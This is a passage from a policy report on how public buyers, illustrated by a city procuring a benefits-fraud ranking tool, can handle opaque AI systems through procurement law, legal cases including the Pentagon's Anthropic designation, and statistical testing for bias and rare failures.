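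These protections are for companies that bid for public contracts. An Italian city would have to follow Article 30 if it bought software to score the bids for its benefits tool, but not when it bought the benefits tool itself. Source code is also of limited use, because the program that runs a frontier model reveals little about the model's behaviour. The phrase "anything else" could cover the weights and training data, and if a court read it that way, Italian buyers could hardly use closed models to evaluate bids.

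Benefit claimants may get more help from the case law behind Article 30, because its reasoning isn't confined to procurement. Article 30's principles come from disputes over software that assigned Italian schoolteachers to posts. In December 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, refused to give weight to the software makers' confidentiality. It reasoned that companies that supply such tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with that power.

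Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an impact assessment before it starts using a system. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval |
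|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person decides | Deputy head of the department |
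| IV | Very high, irreversible | As for Level III | A person decides | Treasury Board |

The explanation a department owes also depends on the level. At the lowest level the department need only publish an explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must explain to anyone refused a benefit the decision in her case. At every level, a department that uses proprietary software must obtain every released version and keep the right to test the system, and to bring in outside experts, for an audit, investigation or court case. A reseller that rents access to a frontier model cannot deliver the model, so the department would have to get the developer's agreement or apply for an exception.

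These rules apply to a Canadian department even when an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score, such as the estimated probability of fraud in a transaction. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions but no cities. In November 2024 the government proposed that departments also test for accuracy and record each time staff override a system (Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024)).

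US federal rules do not bar agencies from buying AI systems that nobody can explain, although a language model can be ineligible for a federal contract if its developer ignores the political neutrality principles described in the previous section. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 even provides for systems that an agency cannot inspect. Among the policies covered in *Flag On The Field* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm McCarter & English, the closest to a bar is a Defense Department principle that AI should be "traceable", which calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and for auditable methods and data sources. However, the department's January 2026 strategy defines responsible AI as models without ideological tuning or usage limits that restrict lawful military applications.

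### What procurement law lets a buyer demand

Where no statute settles the matter, the city can write its own requirement, and a bidder that loses because of that requirement can challenge it. Under the EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, the requirement must relate to what the buyer is purchasing, be proportionate, appear in the tender documents from the start and apply to every bidder alike. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has similar rules. US federal law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require.

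A demand for reasons can easily meet the first condition, because the city owes its applicants reasons and will need the tool's help to give them. A demand that the developer publish research on how all its models work would probably fail, since it concerns the company's general conduct. Proportionality depends on how the tool is used. Requiring a detailed explanation of every output may be reasonable for a tool that affects people's rent but excessive for one that sorts incoming post. If the city wants to add a decisive requirement for explainability after it has opened the bids, it will normally have to start the competition again.

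The buyer must also be able to check bidders' answers. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian electricity tender in which 45% of the marks depended on renewable energy. The court accepted that weighting for an environmental aim but objected to a criterion whose answers the buyer could not effectively verify. A city that awarded marks for "explainability" without a way to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one could be challenged on the same ground. The test with a planted postcode rule, described in the previous section, would give the city at least one way to check.

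Vague wording is a related problem because bidders need to understand a requirement in the same way. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* recommends that buyers specify which aspects of a system's behaviour must be explainable, to whom and at what stage. For the benefits tool, the city might require that, for each selected claim, the tool point an officer to the facts to check and the page where each one appears. Bidders could then demonstrate this on fifty sample claims. An opaque tool could pass, because it would not have to explain why the model ranked the claim fourteenth. If the city needs that explanation, it should say so and accept that no frontier model will qualify.

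Under British law, tender documents may not specify a design where they could appropriately specify performance or function. Requiring a decision tree is therefore riskier than requiring reasons that an officer can verify, even if the city expects only simple models to meet the second requirement.

If a company complains to the US Government Accountability Office that a federal requirement unduly restricts competition, the agency has the burden of showing that the requirement is reasonably necessary to meet its needs. An agency that required explainable models would therefore, if challenged, have to justify the requirement before any bidder had to explain its model. A record of the decisions the agency must give reasons for would be good evidence. American cities follow state and local purchasing law, which varies.

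### Failed bids, low scores and banned suppliers

Officials may mean different things by "disqualifying" a bidder. A bid that fails a pass-fail requirement is rejected, however cheap or accurate it is. A bid that does poorly on a scored criterion only loses marks. Excluding a supplier is more serious, because the buyer rejects the company for what it is or has done, regardless of its current bid.

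| | Pass-fail requirement | Scored criterion | Exclusion of the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The buyer rejects bids that do not meet the published specification | Published criteria, linked to the contract, weigh quality and price | Listed grounds, such as corruption, grave misconduct or serious misrepresentation |
| UK | Much the same, with a preference for functional specifications | Criteria must be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate | Listed grounds, and a central debarment list that ministers control |
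| US federal | The agency cannot award to a proposal that fails a material requirement | The agency must use the factors stated in the solicitation | A finding that the company is not "responsible", or debarment across government |

Suppose the city gives 15 marks out of 100 for explanation. A bidder with a simple points formula earns all 15, plus 58 for accuracy, price and service, for a total of 73. A bidder with an opaque model earns only 2 for explanation but 74 for the rest, and wins with 76. If the city would find that result unacceptable, it should set a minimum mark for explanation in advance, say 8 out of 15. Any bid below the minimum would fail regardless of its total, including the opaque one.

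*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* adds acceptance conditions, which a supplier must satisfy after winning the contract but before the system goes live. They suit claims that are hard to judge from a written bid. For instance, the city could have benefits officers try the tool on realistic cases and refuse to accept it if the officers cannot understand or override its recommendations.

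Being unable to explain a model is not in itself a ground for excluding a supplier under any of these systems, but lying about it can be. A bidder that admits the limits of its model may lose one contract, while one that presents invented explanations as faithful may lose access to others too. The city has good reason to keep those consequences separate, because if it treated an honest "we can't explain it" as misconduct, bidders would soon stop admitting that they can't explain their models.

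### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The most prominent exclusion of an AI company from public contracts concerned control of a model. Anthropic let the US military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

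The department had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, and the courts have ruled differently on them. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one in March and ruled against the government again in August (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The August ruling found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)) and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one (the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)).

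The government argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its model was itself a security risk. The majority agreed, finding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. The worry makes some sense for any technically opaque product. A buyer can't check for hidden limits built in by the developer by reading a model's weights, and an update after testing can change how the model behaves.

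Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its lawyer had told the judges that the government can simply decline to buy a model it is dissatisfied with (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The trade association CCIA objects that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

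Both rulings can stand, at least in theory. The government says the designations are separate actions under different laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The statute in the California case defines the risk as one from "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case refers to "any person". Under the broader wording, the department could win without showing that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or meant to, so uncertainty about what a developer might do counted against the developer.

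Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling remains in force for now.

A city has no such national-security power and shouldn't try to imitate it. But it can ask every bidder to say who can change the model after delivery and how the city would find out. These questions are about the product, and bidders can answer them without explaining the model's outputs.

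### Arguments for rejecting opaque systems

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that buyers don't have to choose between accuracy and a model they can understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) describes a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again using three rules based only on age, sex and number of past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin reasons that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models do about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

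Rudin considers a rule barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She also considers a milder rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule would put a burden of production on the seller. A bidder that had never tried an interpretable model would have nothing to report, and the city could lower its score.

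Most of Rudin's examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of offences. Resellers would answer that a frontier model is worth its price because it can read leases, letters and bank statements, which a points formula can't do. That is a fair point, but the city could use the frontier model only to extract facts, such as the rent stated in the lease, and use a simple formula for the ranking. An officer can check an extracted rent against the page in seconds. The city can measure whether this combination performs as well as a fully opaque tool.

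In a 2017 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, urged core public agencies, including those responsible for welfare, to stop using black-box systems that nobody had reviewed or validated. It asked that such systems at least be open to public auditing and testing. In 2018 the institute also proposed impact assessments and called for vendors to waive trade secrecy. A vendor could meet the 2017 report's minimum with a technically opaque tool, but not if it kept the tool secret. AI Now's position is therefore a strong reason to reject bidders who withhold information, and a weaker reason to reject bidders who have no explanation to give.

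*Licensing High-Risk AI* (2024), by law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, proposes that high-risk systems be unlawful by default until the developer justifies them, by showing among other things that they are accurate and do not discriminate. The developer would carry the burden of persuasion. Justifying a system is different from explaining its inner workings, so good enough test results might meet that burden.

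The city can put the burden of proof on bidders for this contract without a licensing authority, by stating in the tender that it will treat any missing error rate as a failure. A licensing scheme would be slow, and large developers could afford it more easily than small ones. A licence for a general model would also prove little about how well it handles housing claims in one city.

### Arguments against a ban

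The usual counterexample to requiring an explanation comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that showing a system is accurate and reliable can matter more than explaining it. He adds that plausible theories have often led doctors to harmful treatments, so an explanation can create false confidence.

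The comparison with aspirin helps bidders only if they have something like a clinical trial. Aspirin is also the same molecule every year, whereas a developer may replace a model several times during one contract. And a patient takes a drug for her own benefit and can usually refuse it, whereas the housing applicant didn't choose the tool, which the city uses for its own purposes, and the law entitles her to reasons. London's argument supports accepting an opaque tool that the city has tested for a particular task, but it doesn't cover one that decides whether to stop her payments.

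John Zerilli and colleagues accuse the critics of a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). We accept officials' stated reasons even though nobody can trace the events in their brains and people often make up reasons afterwards without realising it. Zerilli and colleagues see little justification for demanding more of a machine. Their argument has some merit, especially if the alternative to the tool is an officer who picks claims by instinct. The city could run the same claim through a model twice, changing only the disability, which it can't do with an officer.

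Still, an officer's supervisor can question her, and her prejudices affect only the claims on her desk. The tool ranks every claim in the city, so one hidden flaw can affect every claimant. In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend holding algorithms to a higher standard than people in some situations. The experiments in the previous section add a practical reason to do so. If models' written reasons routinely omit factors that changed the result, a city that accepts them as readily as a colleague's will trust them too much.

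Lawyers who oppose a ban can also point out that the law requires less explanation than the ban's supporters assume. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish between giving access to everything the government holds and giving reasons for what it does. They argue that a US federal agency can often satisfy the law by explaining what it designed an algorithm to achieve and showing that it works, without accounting for each output in detail. Courts defer to agencies on technical matters, and no federal rule on purchases contradicts this argument.

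The Houston teachers' case is a problem for Coglianese and Lehr's view, because the court let it proceed on the ground that the teachers couldn't check their own scores. European law also gives individuals a right to explanations more specific than a general account. Coglianese and Lehr further assume that the agency knows the tool's objective and has validated the tool, so their argument wouldn't protect a city that bought from a reseller without asking questions.

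A flat rule against unexplainable systems would exclude every product built on a leading developer's model, since those developers admit that they don't fully understand their models. The city would lose tools that translate letters or flag unsigned forms, where an explanation would add almost nothing. The rule might also favor a company that attached a neat but unreliable list of factors to each ranking over one that described the same model candidly.

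Supporters of a ban can reply that they want it only for high-stakes decisions, and that developers will invest in explanation only if they lose sales without it. The first point is sound and answers most of the objection about letters and forms. The second is harder to judge, because one city's contract is unlikely to change a frontier developer's research plans, but a national rule might.

### A graded test for the benefits tool

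These arguments support rejecting some opaque bids and accepting others. The city could assess each bid by asking five questions in order, stopping as soon as an answer rules the bid out.

**Is the system secret or technically opaque?** The bidder should disclose whatever it can, including its instructions to the model and its definition of risk. The city should disqualify a bidder that refuses, because it would otherwise be agreeing to go without information the bidder could provide. If the bidder discloses all this and still can't explain a ranking, the city should move on to the next question.

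**Does the city owe individual reasons for what the tool does?** This depends on how the city plans to use the tool as much as on the product. If a high rank automatically stops someone's payments, an opaque tool leaves the city without an adequate reason to give, and the city should reject it for that use. If an officer investigates before payments stop, she can give the reasons herself.

**Does a simpler model do as well?** The city can test the simpler model and the opaque tool on past claims with reliable outcomes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 these claims were fraudulent and staff can check 1,000. Choosing at random would find about 50 fraudulent claims. If a points formula finds 240 and the opaque tool 250, the ten extra cases are too few to justify losing the ability to explain why a claim was chosen. If the opaque tool finds 340, the city catches 100 more fraudulent claims and investigates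 100 fewer honest tenants, which is a serious argument for buying it. Before seeing the results, the city should decide how large a gain it requires.

**Can the city test the tool's performance?** The city can't make the comparison above if the bidder forbids testing or the city has no usable records. It should disqualify a bidder that forbids testing. If it lacks usable records, it could run the tool for a few months without acting on the rankings, then check them against what happened.

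**Can staff reverse an error before it does harm?** The city should require more evidence when the harm is harder to reverse, much as Canada's directive does with its four levels. A tenant wrongly selected for a check loses some time and privacy if her payments continue, but she may lose her home if they stop, and repaying the arrears later won't get it back.

| Bid | What the answers show | Result |
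|---|---|---|
| A ranking tool whose maker refuses to disclose its definition of risk | Secret by choice | Reject |
| A frontier-model tool that suspends the twenty highest-ranked claims each week | Opaque, reasons owed, harm hard to reverse | Reject for this use |
| A frontier-model tool whose terms forbid testing by the buyer | Nobody outside the company can check its performance | Reject |
| A frontier-model tool that finds 250 cases where a points formula finds 240 | A simpler model does about as well | Reject in favour of the formula |
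| A frontier-model tool that finds 340 cases, with officers investigating while payments continue | Opaque but tested, clearly better, errors reversible | Accept with conditions |
| A disclosed points formula that passes the same tests | Explainable and tested | Accept |
| A frontier-model tool that only flags unsigned forms | Opaque, but staff can check each output at a glance | Accept after a basic accuracy test |

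All the totals assume that the tool treats groups fairly. An opaque tool that found 340 cases by flagging disabled tenants much more often than others would need a separate justification, and might be unlawful even with one.

Under the conditional acceptance, the city should continue payments until an officer finds evidence, forbid staff from citing the rank as a reason, and repeat the tests whenever the reseller changes the underlying model. If any of these conditions lapsed, the tool would move closer to the case in the second row of the table.

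The city can easily put most of the test into a tender. It can make disclosure and access for testing pass-fail requirements, and score the gain over a simple formula with a minimum mark. A French city could not waive the second question for fully automated decisions, and a Canadian department would have to add expert review at the higher levels. But no bidder can answer the second or fifth question on its own, because the city decides what happens to a tenant after the tool ranks her claim. If the city plans to suspend payments automatically, it should change that plan before publishing the tender or buy a tool it can explain.

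## Testing for bias and failure without seeing inside

A city can measure what an AI system does without seeing how it works. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-22, Vought (2025) tells US federal agencies to test the systems that bidders propose "to the greatest extent practicable" before buying. The memorandum recommends demonstrations in conditions close to real use and asks agencies to consider building a test environment on their own networks.

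Testing has to continue after the award. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. When the agency runs its own evaluations, it must use data it has defined, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for others to reproduce. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the old version of a system if a new one falls short.

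A footnote defines explainability as an agency's ability to provide "evidence or reasons" for a system's output. Read literally, this definition could be met by an agency with a good test record, even if nobody could explain the output.

The memorandum sets no sample size or acceptable error rate, and it does not bind cities. Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, writes in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that federal agencies also neglect the memorandum and its companion on AI use, M-25-21. Timm counted more than 50 uses of AI for procurement or administration in civilian agencies' 2026 inventories, of which the agencies had labelled only one high-impact, the category that triggers the strictest checks.

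### Turning a worry into a claim

The city must define fairness in numbers before anyone can test a tool for it. Before looking at any results, the city should write down a statement to test, a measure and a limit. The benefits tool flags a claim when its score passes the cut-off for a check. The statement might be that the tool flags disabled tenants' claims at a rate within 5 percentage points of the rate for other tenants.

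Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give such claims a general form. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the system and call the system compliant when *g* is zero or less. Here

*g* = |flag rate for group A − flag rate for group B| − 5 points

Flag rates are easy to compare, because the city needs only the tool's output and each tenant's group. But unequal flag rates do not prove that the tool treats people with correct claims unequally. Suppose the tool looks for overpayments, which occur in 12% of disabled tenants' claims and 4% of other tenants' claims because the rules for disabled tenants' claims are more complicated. If the tool catches 60% of the overpaid claims in each group and wrongly flags 8% of the correct ones, it will flag about 14% of disabled tenants' claims and 10% of other tenants' claims. The city could therefore compare how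 often the tool flags correct claims in each group. That is closer to what the applicant cares about, but someone has to establish which claims were correct. Old case files are not enough, since they usually record outcomes only for claims that an officer chose to check.

Statistics cannot determine the limit either. In a city with 10,000 disabled claimants, a gap of 5 percentage points means that 500 more of them face a check than if the tool flagged them at the same rate as everyone else. Deciding whether that is tolerable is the council's job, because a bidder would probably pick a limit its product can meet.

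### What 500 claims can prove

Suppose the city runs 500 past claims through the tool. It flags 30 of the 300 from group A, tenants without a disability, and 28 of the 200 from group B, disabled tenants. The rates are 10% and 14%, so the gap is 4 points. Another 500 claims would give a somewhat different gap, and a 95% confidence interval measures that uncertainty. If the city drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The usual formula for large samples is

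(*p*B − *p*A) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*A(1 − *p*A)/*n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B)/*n*B ]

where *p* is the flag rate in each group and *n* is the number of claims. With these figures, the square root is √(0.09/300 + 0.1204/200), or about 0.030. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.9 points, so the interval runs from about −1.9 to 9.9.

That interval includes both zero and 5. The evidence therefore proves neither an applicant's claim that there is a gap nor a vendor's claim that the gap is under 5 points, so whichever of them carries the burden of proof loses.

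Collecting more claims at the same rates narrows the interval, but it helps the applicant first.

| Claims tested | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Applicant proves a gap? | Vendor proves it is under 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 of 300 | 28 of 200 | −1.9 to 9.9 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 120 of 1,200 | 112 of 800 | 1.1 to 6.9 | Yes | No |
| About 17,300 | 10% of 10,380 | 14% of 6,920 | 3.0 to 5.0 | Yes | Only just |

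The last row is calculated backwards from the margin of only 1 point between the gap the vendor found and the limit. If 60% of the claims come from group A, the vendor needs (1.96/0.01)² × (0.09/0.6 + 0.1204/0.4), or about 17,300 claims in total. Even then, a vendor whose true gap is 4 points would pass only about half the time, because the gap in its sample could easily come out slightly higher. For a four-in-five chance of passing, it would need about 35,000 claims.

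The number is large because this tool is so close to the limit. A tool that flagged 12% of both groups would have more than an 80% chance of passing with 2,000 claims. Putting the burden on the vendor is therefore hardest on borderline products, which a city might want if it is worried about the disabled tenants in its caseload.

Cen and Alur connect this arithmetic to legal presumptions. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the null is that the tool complies, whoever doubts the tool has to produce that evidence, and if the null is that it does not comply, its maker has to. The choice of null also changes what each side wants to disclose. A vendor that benefits from a presumption of compliance has no reason to hand over more claims, since a larger sample can only put the presumption at risk.

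New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit each year for automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which hypothesis the auditor should try to reject. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, a fair tool can never produce a significant result, because failing to find a gap does not prove that there is none. A buyer can avoid this problem by adding a sentence to the test plan, such as "the bidder must show that the whole 95% interval lies within 5 points of zero".

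A 95% interval demands more certainty than the civil standard of proof, so a judge could reach a different answer on the same figures.

### Passing the four-fifths rule with the same data

A bidder could present the 500 claims much more favourably by using the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 US hiring guidelines. The rule divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one, and a result below 0.8 suggests a disparate impact. Selection is the good outcome in hiring, so the equivalent for the benefits tool is avoiding a check, which 90% of group A and 86% of group B did. Dividing 86 by 90 gives 0.96, which passes easily. If the city instead divides the flag rates, 10% by 14%, it gets 0.71, which would fail.

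The four-fifths rule is a poor guide when the bad outcome is rare. A tool that flagged 1% of one group and 20% of the other would still pass if the rule were applied to the shares not flagged, since 80 divided by 99 is 0.81, even though it flagged the second group at twenty times the rate. The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size, so it can be the same for 50 claims as for 50,000. A city that receives a four-fifths result should ask for the four counts behind it and use them to calculate the gap between the groups and its confidence interval.

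The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January, according to the National Law Review. Employers could still do the same arithmetic, whatever its legal force. They would also still have a reason to measure, because liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues.

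### Failures too rare to show up in a sample

Some failures are serious enough that the city would want almost none, such as the tool confusing two tenants with the same name and scoring one of them on the other's income. If a bidder reports that this never happened in 200 test claims, that proves little, because a tool that made the mistake once in every 100 claims on average would get through 200 without one about 13% of the time.

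The rule of three is a quick way to judge such reports. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the city can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the 200 claims, the bound is 1.5%. To show a rate under 1 in 1,000, the bidder needs about 3,000 clean trials.

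One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, which is above the bidder's target. With one failure, the bidder would have needed about 4,700 trials to stay under it. If the bidder then repairs the fault and reruns only the claim that failed, it shows only that the repair works on that claim, because the other 2,999 results came from the version before the repair.

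The trials must also be independent and resemble the claims the city will receive. Three thousand copies of one lease with different names test only how the tool reads that lease. Even a rate under 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a city that processes 40,000 claims a year could still see up to 40 such mix-ups annually. Proving a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a mix-up, which is more claims than most cities will ever receive, so cities need another source of assurance against the rarest failures.

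### Changing only the protected trait

Comparing 14% with 10% does not show why the rates differ. Disabled tenants may live in different housing or send in more documents, and the tool may be reacting to those differences. A paired test isolates one cause. The city takes a real claim, makes a copy that differs only in whether the tenant has a disability, and runs both through the tool. The hiring and loan experiments by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues worked this way.

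Only the pairs in which the result changes carry information about the gap. Suppose the city runs 1,000 pairs. The tool treats both versions alike in 940 pairs, flags only the version with a disability in 40, and flags only the version without one in 20. The gap is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, and the standard formula for paired data gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. Testing 2,000 separate claims would take the same number of runs but give an interval twice as wide, because pairing compares each claim with itself, so differences between tenants cancel out.

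Because a language model's answers can vary, the city should also run a few hundred unchanged claims twice. If 6% of those answers also change, most of the 60 changed pairs are due to chance. The split of 40 to 20 would still be evidence of bias, since random changes should be about equally common in both directions. But the city would also know that about one tenant in seventeen gets a check or escapes one by chance, which is a separate fault.

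Cen and Alur describe a stricter version of the same idea, individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment:

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The left side is the difference between the tool's outputs for two claims, *x* and *x*′. The right side is the difference between the claims, multiplied by a constant *L* that sets how sensitive the tool may be. The rule has to hold for every possible pair, so a single bad pair shows that the tool violates it, but testing a sample can't prove that the tool complies. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how similar two claims are, which someone has to do before the rule can be applied.

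Paired tests can miss disparities that group comparisons detect. If the tool penalises ground-floor flats with adapted bathrooms, deleting the word "disabled" from a claim will change nothing, and the tool will pass while still flagging disabled tenants more often. Deleting every detail connected with disability creates a different problem, because the copy may no longer look like a claim anyone would submit. The city therefore needs both tests. If the group gap is wide and the paired gap is close to zero, the next step is to find out which other details the tool is using and whether they are related to overpayments.

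### When the city does not know who is disabled

All these group comparisons depend on knowing who belongs to which group, and many buyers, like South Wales Police, do not know. A housing department may know which tenants receive a disability benefit, but not which other tenants are disabled and never claimed one.

Missing group data is a bigger problem than a small sample. Suppose the city had another 50 claims on top of the 500, 10 of them flagged, and didn't know which of the 50 tenants were disabled. If the 10 flagged tenants were all disabled and the other 40 were not, the gap would rise to 9.3 points. If only the other 40 were disabled, it would be −1.2 points. The city can reduce sampling error by testing more claims, but the uncertainty from missing data will stay as large if it still doesn't know the group for one claim in eleven.

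Analysts sometimes infer ethnicity from names and addresses, but disability is harder to infer, and wrong guesses can hide a real gap between groups. New York's rules forbid auditors to use inferred data, so people who did not state their race or sex are excluded from that part of the audit. Cen and Alur note that even an employer with a large set of records may then need synthetic applicants to get a statistically significant result.

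A city would probably do better to ask a random sample of claimants about the trait being tested, explain why, and keep the answers from the staff who decide claims. Some people may refuse, especially those with most to fear from a fraud team, so the city should report how many did. Paired tests avoid this problem because the tester writes the trait into the claim.

### Testing the product and testing it again

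The city is buying a system built around the developer's model, but the bidder's documents usually describe the model itself. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* recommends that agencies treat the model, the system around it, the task and the contract as one unit for testing. A reseller may add filters, an integrator may add a search component, and the agency adds its own documents and access rules. Any of these can change the results, so the test record should be dated and list the exact model version, the reseller's instructions, the connected data sources and the settings.

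TAIRC lists changes that can invalidate earlier tests, including a new model version, revised instructions, an altered safety filter, a different source of documents and a new subcontractor. The product's name may stay the same after any of these changes.

Repeating the full test after every small change would be expensive, so the city could keep a set of 200 reference claims and run them each week. It would first measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. A larger shift would suggest that a supplier had changed the model without saying so, and would trigger the full test. The weekly check would catch a complete replacement of the model more reliably than a subtle change affecting a few tenants.

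Keeping test data from the vendor, as M-25-22 calls for, is hard when the tool runs on the reseller's servers, because the reseller receives every claim the city tests. The city can still withhold the outcomes and group labels, mix test claims with ordinary ones, and use new claims for each important test. Testing on the city's own network would help less if the tool still sends text to the developer's model elsewhere.

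Repeated testing also makes misleading results more likely. If a tool treats everyone alike and the city checks it for bias on ten protected traits at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. A vendor can exploit the same effect by testing until one run passes. The city should name its main comparison in advance and require bidders to report every run, including those they stopped early.

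### What auditors need to see

The procedure so far needs only query access, also called black-box access, which means the tester chooses the inputs and records the outputs. Cen and Alur compare this with other kinds of access an auditor might have. Applied to the benefits tool, their comparison would be roughly as follows.

| Access | What an auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
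| Training data | Whether disabled people are badly under-represented | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models |
| Training procedure | What the developer rewarded the model for doing | How it behaves, and whether the training worked as intended |
| Design without the weights | Which facts the tool takes in and how its parts connect | Its error rates |
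| Queries to the finished tool | Error rates and paired results on claims of the auditor's choice | The developer's reasons and intentions |
| The finished model's weights | All of the above row, plus internal signals of a trait such as disability | The developer's reasons and intentions |

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least query access. This access yields evidence about the product itself, exposes few secrets, and lets auditors run the same test on competing tools. They doubt that an auditor needs stronger access to measure rates such as those in New York's audits, provided the auditor knows what kinds of people the tool will assess.

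Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with the weights can search systematically for inputs that make a model fail, while one limited to queries has to guess them. Cen and Alur partly agree, because queries can reveal a problem without indicating how to fix it and cannot show what the developer knew or intended. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have asked about it at the start.

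The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they concern different failures. A few thousand queries will reveal a gap of several points between common groups, but even a million may not reveal a fault that appears only when a lease contains a particular phrase. The city should insist on querying the configured tool and seeing the reseller's instructions, and leave the weights to a regulator or specialist with the skill to use them.

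*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that companies' internal teams have the deepest access to their systems, while outside researchers can often only query them, and that companies are becoming more secretive as they compete. But it also notes that outsiders and users see behaviour that controlled tests miss. For example, a benefits officer who notices that the tool keeps flagging tenants from one sheltered-housing block has evidence that the developer's auditors could not have had.

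### Who pays for the proof

Checking a tool's results costs much more than running claims through it. If each run costs 5p and an officer needs an hour, at £30, to establish whether a claim was correct, running 17,300 claims costs £865 and checking them all costs £519,000, which may exceed the price of the contract. Comparing flag rates avoids most of that expense, so a city with little money will be drawn to it, even though it provides less information about honest tenants.

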